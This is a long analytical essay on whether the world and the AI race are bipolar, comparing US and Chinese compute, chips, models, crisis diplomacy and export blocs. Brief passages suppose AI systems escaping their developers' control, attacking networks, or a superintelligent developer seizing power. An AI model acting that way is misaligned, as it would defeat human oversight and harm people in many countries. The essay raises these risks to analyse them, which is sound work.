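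A country can be strong enough to compete with the leading power without being its equal. Under Lind's GDP threshold, a country with a fifth of the leader's output could count as the second pole. Such a country could be a dangerous rival, as the Soviet Union was. The two powers would lack the equality that Mearsheimer expected to make war less tempting, but the gap between them could also be smaller than the one Wohlforth thought would deter challengers. An unequal pair might behave as either theory predicts, or as neither does.

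### The case that the United States is still alone

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) call the present system "partial unipolarity". They accept that China has closed much of the economic gap with the United States since the 1990s, but argue that it has closed far less of the gap in military reach and the least in technology.

They measure technology by what companies earn from it. American firms took 53 percent of the world's profits in high-tech industries, while Chinese firms took 6 percent. In 2021 the United States received $125 billion in payments for the use of intellectual property, such as patents, and China received almost $12 billion.

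Lind's method would expose a weakness in these measures. Germany received $59 billion and Japan $47 billion in the same year, so a ranking by royalties would put both far above China, though hardly anyone thinks they are stronger powers. Low profits are also a doubtful sign of weakness. Lind describes fierce competition in China that keeps shrinking firms' margins, but a factory can produce drones even at almost no profit.

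Their military evidence is stronger. Brooks and Wohlforth counted 13 kinds of system that let a country control the open sea, the air and space, including aircraft carriers, satellites and heavy transport planes. China had less than 20 percent of the American level in eight of them, and more than a third in only two. The United States had 68 nuclear submarines to China's 12, and the US Navy could hear China's submarines, while its own were too quiet for China to track.

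Lind answers that the Soviet Union could not control the oceans either, and had no hope of winning an air battle over the Mediterranean or a fleet battle in the Atlantic. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the Soviet Union didn't need to control them, because its army already stood in the middle of Europe, one of the world's richest regions. Wagner explained the Cold War in much the same way. China holds nothing comparable, and so far has changed the map only by building artificial islands in the South China Sea. Even taking Taiwan would not give it control of Asia.

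Much of this disagreement is about what a great power must be able to do. China qualifies if a great power only has to be able to put up a serious fight against the strongest state, because the United States would find it very hard to bring effective force into East Asia during a war. China does not yet qualify under Monteiro's definition, which also requires the ability to fight far from home on something like the American scale.

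Alliances also make it harder to count the powers. Vagle and Brooks estimate that if the United States and its allies cut off trade with China together, China would lose 5 to 11 times as much as the United States in the short run. If the United States acted alone, its losses would be nearly as high as China's. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, their book also finds that the United States and its allies earn 84 percent of the world's high-tech profits. These figures measure a bloc's strength, which the leading state can use only if its allies agree.

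### The case for several great powers

Joshua Shifrinson, another political scientist, thinks unipolarity is over but leaves open whether two powers or several have replaced it. Like Lind, he does not require great powers to be equals. In a response to Brooks and Wohlforth on the website of CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, he notes that Austria-Hungary and Russia were technologically backward in 1914 but central to the war that followed. He argues that a great power needs only "good enough" technology to affect the decisions of other leading states. He would give India extra credit for its geography and nuclear weapons, and Japan for its ability to build such weapons.

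He also looks at how the United States behaves. American officials worry that they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and they are recruiting India and Japan against China, which a country without rivals would not need to do.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) answer in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* that his standard is so low that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would meet it. By that standard, the Cold War and every other system would be multipolar, so calling a system multipolar would explain nothing. They also reject the suggestion that the European Union is a pole, because its members decide separately whether to fight, even though its economy is about as large as America's.

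The best evidence for multipolarity is the growth of countries below the top two. By Lind's figures, middle powers such as Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and Turkey produced about 15 percent of the world's GDP in 1990 and about 30 percent in 2022. Their share of military spending also doubled, to about 15 percent. The Stimson Center argues that this makes it hard for the United States to build a large coalition against China like the one it built against the Soviet Union. That may well be right, but states can become less willing to follow a superpower without becoming superpowers themselves, as happened in Europe in the early 1970s.

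Lind thinks the two powers already behave like rivals in a bipolar world. Her 2025 article cites American threats over Chinese-run infrastructure at the Panama Canal and American military pressure on Venezuela, which had close economic ties to China. This is weak evidence for bipolarity, since the United States also intervened in Latin America when there were several great powers and when it was the only one.

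On the whole, China has a good claim to be a great power alongside the United States, and no third country does. The two are less equal than Lind's GDP figure suggests, and their rivalry has no equivalent of the divided Europe that made the Cold War so tense.

### Measuring AI alone

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Segal calls the AI world bipolar. He counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined computing power of large groups of AI chips), and China had 15 percent. These shares come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI.

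Fifteen is 20 percent of 75. That would be enough for a great power if Lind's threshold for GDP (17 percent) applied to compute, but not if the threshold for military spending (23 percent) did.

More recent estimates are lower. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is therefore about 14 percent of the American share. The table adds other figures from Epoch AI and Segal, and investment figures from *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's AI Index. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used American chip that first shipped in 2022.

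| Measure | United States | China | China's level as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% of the world total | 15% | 20% |
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% of the world total | About 10% | 14% |
| AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic | Six leading firms | About 10% |
| Large data centre | Colossus 2, the world's largest | Huawei's Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents | 7% |
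| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 4% |
| New chips, 2026 | Nvidia, 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei, 880,000 | Under 4% |

Some rows understate China's position. Private investment leaves out government money, which matters more in China. The last row compares two companies, and Nvidia sells to customers worldwide. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese compute as a lower bound because so little is public.

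Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total of roughly 2 million, or about 12 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates for the world. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling, 290,000 and 1.6 million, would put China's share at about 9 and 17 percent. Even the high figure leaves China far behind the United States.

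### Why China makes so little compute

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, each about seven times as powerful on paper as Huawei's.

Huawei's immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor. It has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. By then its processors would be the bigger problem, because export controls keep the company that makes them from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits.

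Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Huawei's newest chip may also move as much data per dollar as Nvidia's, which matters for some parts of running a model.

The United States also depends on a foreign supplier, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Waltz thought superpowers were safer because they could rely on their own efforts, but America's lead in compute depends on an island that China claims. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, so a war over Taiwan would hurt both countries.

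The gap also depends on American policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule that followed could allow exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million H200s would provide more compute than everything Huawei makes in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million would exceed what China could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But China may not want to depend on them. TIME cites reports that Chinese customs officials blocked the chips at first.

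The United States leads in AI and can partly decide how strong China becomes in it by changing the rules on chip exports, at least until China can make better chips. No American president could have made the Soviet economy much larger by changing an export rule.

### Models, researchers and electricity

China is much closer to the United States in model quality. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, according to *US vs China*. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These votes are a limited guide to how well a model would carry out a long scientific or military task.

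China also makes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though they trail the strongest American models by some months. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and train new ones. Efficient design can also make up for some missing hardware. Stanford HAI reports that the model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

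Compute still matters when two countries have equally good models. If each copy needs the same hardware, a country with seven times the compute can run seven times as many copies to write software, test drug designs or look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. China nearly matches the United States in what a single model can do, but is well behind in how much work all its models can do together.

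Researchers are another Chinese strength. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. If more of the researchers trained in China stayed or returned, the balance would shift toward China even if neither country's supply of chips changed.

Electricity may help China later. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks that China could overtake the United States after 2030, when American data centres may run short of power and China may have learned to make the most advanced chip-printing machines. Epoch AI also doubts that China will make such machines before 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is more cautious and assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11 percent to about 15 percent by 2031, with Europe at about 5 percent.

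### Whether thresholds from GDP apply to AI

Lind could test her measures against a list of great powers that scholars already agreed on. No such list exists for AI, so nobody knows whether a country needs 5, 20 or 50 percent of the leader's compute to compete seriously.

Compute also grows far faster than GDP, so the same ratio between two countries represents a much shorter lag in compute. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American compute has grown at that rate, a country with 14 percent as much has what the United States had about 20 months earlier. For GDP growing 2 percent a year, the same ratio would be a lag of about a century.

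How much a 20-month lead matters depends on how AI progresses. If progress is steady, a follower 20 months behind can field most of the same weapons and tools before the leader gains much from them, and Shifrinson's idea of "good enough" technology applies. But if AI systems speed up the development of better ones, a short lead could keep growing. Segal makes this point about countries further down the ranking, but it could also apply to China. The balance of power in AI would then become unipolar, even if the world as a whole still had two great powers.

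AI is already closer to having one power than two if compute is the only measure. The United States has several times as much compute as all other countries combined, excluding China. But AI is bipolar when judged by the quality of models.

### Whether companies count as powers

Private companies own most of America's AI capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Segal notes that the US government put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who thinks technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. They could, for example, cut a weak state off from their models during a dispute over taxes.

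AI companies are not great powers by the usual definition, because a great power has no authority above it. Governments can tax these companies, seize their data centres and arrest their managers. Even the English East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India, could not stop the British government from taking over its territories in 1858.

The companies that build the most advanced models also don't always own the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the top developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share is growing. Segal thinks a developer with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, might be able to seize power with cyberattacks or new weapons. Such a company could resist its own government, and the definition would no longer rule it out as a power.

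For now, private ownership also makes it harder to count great powers. Lind leaves out Japan and Germany because they have not turned their wealth into military strength, and American compute is in a similar position until the government can use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk while its forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Chinese companies do not always want what their government wants either, but Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. China may therefore be able to direct a larger share of its compute towards the rivalry, though it has less in total.

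## Whether two AI powers would keep the peace

Two leading AI powers could agree on limits more easily than five or ten could, but several older reasons to expect peace between two great powers are weaker for AI. The United States and China each know who their main rival is but know much less about what it can do, and a lead in AI could grow faster than either government can respond. Nuclear weapons still make open war very dangerous, but they do less to prevent sabotage.

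In this section, "stability" means peace between great powers.

### Whether the race has a finish line

Some people think that a lead in self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the research to build better AI, could end the rivalry. The leader's systems would improve faster and faster, and the leader could use them to disarm its rival before the rival caught up.

Suppose two countries each double their AI capability every six months, and one is six months behind. The leader's AI then starts to improve itself and doubles in capability every month for eight months, until it reaches some limit. The follower goes through the same process six months later. (The numbers are invented.)

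| Months after the leader's AI starts to improve itself | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 times |
| 8 | 256 | 4 | 64 times |
| 14 | 256 | 256 | None |

The leader is never more than six months ahead, but for a while it is 64 times as capable. If it needs years to turn that advantage into factories and weapons, the follower will catch up first. But if the leader can disable the follower's armed forces or data centres within a few months, the follower may never catch up.

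*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel 2026) argues that a lasting lead is unlikely, because Chinese labs usually trail American ones by only months and spend far less, and because America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. The small gap between labs is less reassuring than it sounds, since the leader in the example is also only months ahead. The nuclear case is better evidence, because the United States did not disarm the Soviet Union in those four years, though it had few bombs for much of that time.

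Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the race has no single finish line. The two countries compete to build better models, to secure chips and data centres, to get the rest of the world to use their technology, and to put AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others, so he expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity in which each country leads in some of them. Dan Wang, a technology writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, also doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, and thinks manufacturing and electricity will matter a great deal.

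Kahl's argument fits AI that spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did. It is weaker against the fear of self-improving AI, because an AI that could do most kinds of research might help its owner in all of these areas at once.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, studied what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, were imminent or already existed. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

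- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes
- political effects that follow from the other changes

The last two could easily weaken the country that built AGI first. CNAS also stresses that AGI would not automatically turn into power, because it would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. The harder it is to turn AGI into power, the more time a follower has to catch up.

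### Knowing what the rival has

Mearsheimer thought two rivals would miscalculate less because each knows who will oppose it. That holds for AI, but a government also needs to know how strong its rival is, and much of what makes an AI project strong is hard to see. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and anyone can test a released model. Training methods, unreleased models and what a data centre is computing are much easier to hide.

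The United States had a similar problem with Soviet missiles. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programme. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a few, but photographs cannot correct a mistake about a rival's algorithms.

CNAS warns that AGI might not arrive as a single event or in a way outsiders could observe. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, considers whether the worst risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The two are hard to separate, because a country that doesn't know how far its rival has got has a strong reason to hurry.

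Talks can reduce the uncertainty a little. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that discussing AI safety with China gives the United States insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably learns about the United States in the same way.

### Learning from AI crises

Waltz expected repeated crises to make two rivals careful. The United States and the Soviet Union had time to learn from theirs. The Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after the first Soviet atomic test, and the first limits on the two countries' own nuclear arsenals came ten years later. Nuclear missiles also changed little in how they worked between crises, so leaders could still apply what they had learned. If AI changes as much in a year as missiles did in a decade, countries may replace their AI systems before leaders learn how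 to handle them.

Leaders also have to know who caused a crisis. Kennedy knew that the Soviet Union had put the missiles in Cuba, but if an AI system attacked an American power grid, leaders might not know whether it was working for the Chinese government, working for criminals, or out of its developers' control. Each government would be quick to suspect the other, its only serious rival.

A direct line could help here. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set one up for AI incidents, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compare it to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline only after the Cuban crisis, so the AI powers are ahead in this respect. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes'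 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was not clear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Crisis calls also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. But at the September summit, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

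### Depending on other countries for chips

Neither country can yet rely on itself in AI as fully as Waltz thought superpowers could. The United States needs Taiwan's chips, so it cannot treat Taiwan as a minor ally whose loss it could absorb. Germany was in a somewhat similar position in 1914, when it felt it could not let Austria-Hungary collapse. The United States should depend less on Taiwan as factories elsewhere become able to make the same chips.

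China depends on chips that the United States controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is "probably many years behind".

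Dependence on a rival can lead to war if the rival cuts off something essential. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until it stopped in the summer of 1941. Japan had perhaps two years' worth in storage, and it attacked in December instead of waiting for it to run out. China is under much less pressure, because the chips it already has will keep working and it can make some of its own. The parallel would be closer if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power and that they could not get enough compute to keep up.

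### Watching only each other

Deutsch and Singer feared that two great powers would become fixated on each other, and there are signs of this in American AI policy. In May 2026 President Trump put off an executive order on reviewing advanced models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that" (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

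China may be less focused on AGI than the United States is. CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide the country's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. If so, the United States is partly racing against what it expects China to do. China could still respond to American efforts by racing too, as countries do in Richardson's equations.

Having more AI powers would not necessarily help. Each country would have to divide its attention among more countries, but that slows an arms race only if some of them are not its rivals. Ferguson also describes two simultaneous races, one between the United States and China and one among a handful of companies. American companies would probably still race each other if China dropped out.

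### Striking before the rival pulls ahead

Copeland expects a great power to consider preventive war when it foresees a steep and lasting decline. A rival's self-improving AI could cause such a decline within months. CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases, and the table applies Copeland's reasoning to each.

| Phase | Who has the strongest reason to attack | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both are pursuing AGI | Neither, if the race looks close | Each can still hope to win or catch up |
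| One is about to get it | The other | This may be its last chance to prevent it |
| Only one has it | Either | The follower fears permanent weakness, and the leader fears losing its advantage |
| Both have it | Whichever expects to fall behind | Its position will get worse if it waits |

Nuclear weapons are a strong reason not to attack in any of these phases. Suppose a government thinks its country has a 10 percent chance of surviving a war now, and no chance of surviving one after its rival has AGI. If it cares only about survival, it should attack only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the later war will come. Past cases also suggest that governments would hold back. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, but neither country went ahead, even though China was far weaker then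 than it is now.

This restraint depends on each side keeping a second-strike capability. An AI that could track submarines and mobile missiles, or disable the systems that launch them, might eliminate that capability. The follower might also attack because it wrongly believed the leader was close to having such an AI.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Governments that would not risk open war might still sabotage a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed basing deterrence on the threat of sabotage, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if necessary. No country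 would make the attempt if it expected this response. They thought the threat already existed because data centres are hard to protect. They wanted governments to make it more predictable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power retaliates after being attacked, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The saboteur also has to trust its intelligence about how advanced the project is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that rivals cannot observe each other's progress reliably enough. A country could strike too late, after the dangerous system exists, or strike early and start a war over a project that was no threat.

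Sabotage may also achieve too little. If a country's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, destroying half of it sets its compute back about seven months, and destroying 90 percent sets it back about two years. Copies of the trained models may survive elsewhere. Supporters can reply that a seven-month delay matters a great deal if the leader is only six months ahead.

In a CNAS study, Jacob Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse how they would decide whether to block a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to steal the technology if China develops AGI first. He thinks the United States should even consider military strikes on the data centres involved. Advice like this gives China a reason to hide its most advanced work, which would make the threat of sabotage a less stable deterrent.

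In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making the AI industry more resilient instead. (This is Karl Mueller of RAND, not the John Mueller who called nuclear weapons irrelevant.) In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. For AI, that could mean spreading compute over many sites and keeping spare chips and copies of important models. Resilience is the closest thing in AI to a second-strike capability, because a country that can survive the loss of some data centres has less reason to panic in a crisis.

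Resilience and deterrence by sabotage work against each other, because nobody can credibly threaten to disable a project that is built to survive attacks. The superpowers faced a similar choice over missile defences, and in 1972 they agreed to limit them so that both sides would remain vulnerable. Resilience also protects a country only from attacks on its AI, so it would not help much if the rival's AI could disarm the country's nuclear forces.

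### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have moved towards cooperation while still competing. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Officials held a dialogue on AI in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) describes it as the first under the two countries' trade consultations. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

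Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

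The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no rule about military operations. Even Bessent's version leaves unclear what counts as "major" or as involvement. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day, after a few seconds' thought about each, is involved in some sense, and the other side would have no way to check how involved the officer was.

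The two governments also chose to limit the talks. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The new chip restrictions had come three days earlier. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal will test the improvement in relations. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

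### Whether two can agree more easily than many

The best reason to expect an agreement is that both countries could lose control of AI. A system that escaped its developers could harm people in both countries, whichever one built it.

Suppose several equally capable countries compete to build an advanced AI, and being first is worth 100 points to each. If all of them test their systems carefully, each has the same chance of being first, and there is a 2 percent chance that the winning system escapes control. If only one country skips the tests, it will certainly be first, but the risk rises to 10 percent. With two countries, skipping the tests gains a country 50 points on average and adds 8 percentage points of risk. The country should therefore test if it thinks it would lose more than 625 points in a disaster, or about six times the value of winning.

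| Countries | Average gain from skipping the tests | A disaster has to cost more than | Chance that all keep the agreement, if each is 90% likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 625 | 81% |
| 5 | 80 | 1,000 | 59% |
| 10 | 90 | 1,125 | 35% |

With these invented numbers, a world with two AI powers does better. But if one of the two skips the tests, the other should skip them too, because it would lose the lead by testing carefully, and the winning system would be no safer. So each side has to believe the other is really testing, but AI projects are hard to inspect.

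There are also arguments against having only two powers. The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that worries about who gains more do the most harm to cooperation when there are only two states. If an agreement is worth 6 points to China and 4 to the United States, an American government that cares mainly about its lead will refuse it. If there were several powers, both countries could still gain on the others. Larger groups can also cooperate. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and the limits lasted until the mid-1930s.

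The number of governments also understates how many parties have to comply. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between two main players, the United States and China. But the American government cannot promise that its companies will test their models if testing is voluntary. China's government has more control over its companies, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people abroad have already downloaded.

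Two strong rivals can sometimes set rules for everyone else. Drexel points out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and helped create a treaty and an inspection agency while their own arms race continued. He expects any controls on AI to come from similar self-interest. Ferguson goes further and wants a negotiated AI arms-control agreement, like those that followed the crises of the early 1960s. He saw little sign of one in June 2026, and the steps announced since then do not limit what either country may build.

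Warnings about accidents are easier to agree on than limits. If an American system escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, the United States would want China to know that the attack was not deliberate. But it might also want to hide an embarrassing failure, as the Soviet Union did after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. The first public alarm came from Sweden. Five months later, the Soviet Union and other governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report such accidents quickly.

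## What two AI blocs would mean for other states and for lock-in

Other countries can bargain when they have two AI suppliers to choose from, but most depend on foreign AI in ways that let a supplier cut them off or monitor them. The same technology could help dictators stay in power. A second AI power makes it less likely that one government will lock in the world's future, but the two powers could agree to leave each other's political systems alone.

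In this section, "stability" means the survival of states, including how much independence they keep. The part on lock-in is also about durability.

### How dependence on foreign AI works

Suppose a hospital in Kenya pays for an American model to summarise patients' records. The hospital sends each record to a data centre that uses chips from Taiwan. One American company owns the model, and another may run the cloud service that hosts it. Whoever controls the model, the cloud service, the data centre or the chips can interrupt the hospital's access, and some of these parties can also see how the hospital uses the model.

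| Layer | What a supplier can withhold | What it can monitor | How soon a cut-off hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New chips, repairs, software updates | Who buys them and, under some licences, who uses them | Over years |
| Data centres | Construction and operation | Who enters and who rents capacity | Within days, if the supplier runs the site |
| Cloud services | Accounts and stored data | Who the customers are, how much they compute, sometimes their data | Within hours |
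| Models used over the internet | Access, or the best version | Questions and answers | Within hours |
| Open-weight models run at home | Future versions | Usually nothing | Slowly, as the model ages |
| Technical standards | Compatibility with the supplier's products | Little | Over years |

A country can store oil or ammunition for an emergency, but not AI services. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, point out that every query to a frontier model needs a working connection to somebody else's equipment. They think a cut-off would do limited damage today, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces need frontier AI to function. The damage would grow as more of them relied on it.

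Cloud companies have already cut off customers for political reasons. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it that India had no power to lift. Nayara lost access to its email and sued, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

Both powers also have laws that help them monitor foreign users. A 2018 American law lets authorities order American companies to hand over data stored abroad, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to help with the state's intelligence work.

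A country can reduce these risks by running foreign models in its own data centres, but Winter-Levy and Leicht note that the models still need updates and the chips still need replacing. Standards also create dependence, though more slowly. Programmers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips to run on Huawei's, so a country that equips its ministries and universities with one supplier's products will find it expensive to switch later.

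### What the United States offers

The American government wants other countries to buy the full AI "stack", from chips to finished applications. In April 2026 it invited groups of companies to propose export packages. *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (International Trade Administration, 2026) counts 78 applications, and in November the government chose the first 33. American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. (The government now officially writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI".) Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals that don't include the full stack.

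It is unclear how much difference the programme will make. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, the buyers would owe the United States little.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. It grew from 7 signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Some members get specific benefits, and IANS's *AI security* (2026) mentions $50 million in aid for a logistics platform in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines. By August 2026, 35 countries had also signed a separate statement on AI that commits them to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*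 (2026). American terms can therefore affect a country's own AI laws.

In November, ten members, including India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

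Membership did not protect Singapore from new American controls the same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the United States thinks chips there are unusually likely to reach unauthorised users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do. The United States may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

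The deal with Qatar on 23 November also favours American operators. It allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies run. The deal restricts who can enter the sites or use the chips remotely, and American officials will monitor compliance. Qatar will host a great deal of compute but will control at most a third of these chips, subject to those restrictions.

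### What China offers

China's most useful offer is its open-weight models, which are free and can still be used by a government if its relations with China turn bad. In *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, a set of Atlantic Council forecasts (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026), deBlanc-Knowles suggests that free models and a focus on practical uses could win China much of the world market.

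Free models still come with some Chinese influence. Many of them avoid questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 or repeat the official line. But users can change an open model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered such questions.

China has less hardware to offer because it doesn't make enough good chips even for itself. Countries that want Chinese models will therefore often run them on American-designed chips, which makes the two "stacks" less separate than the two governments might like.

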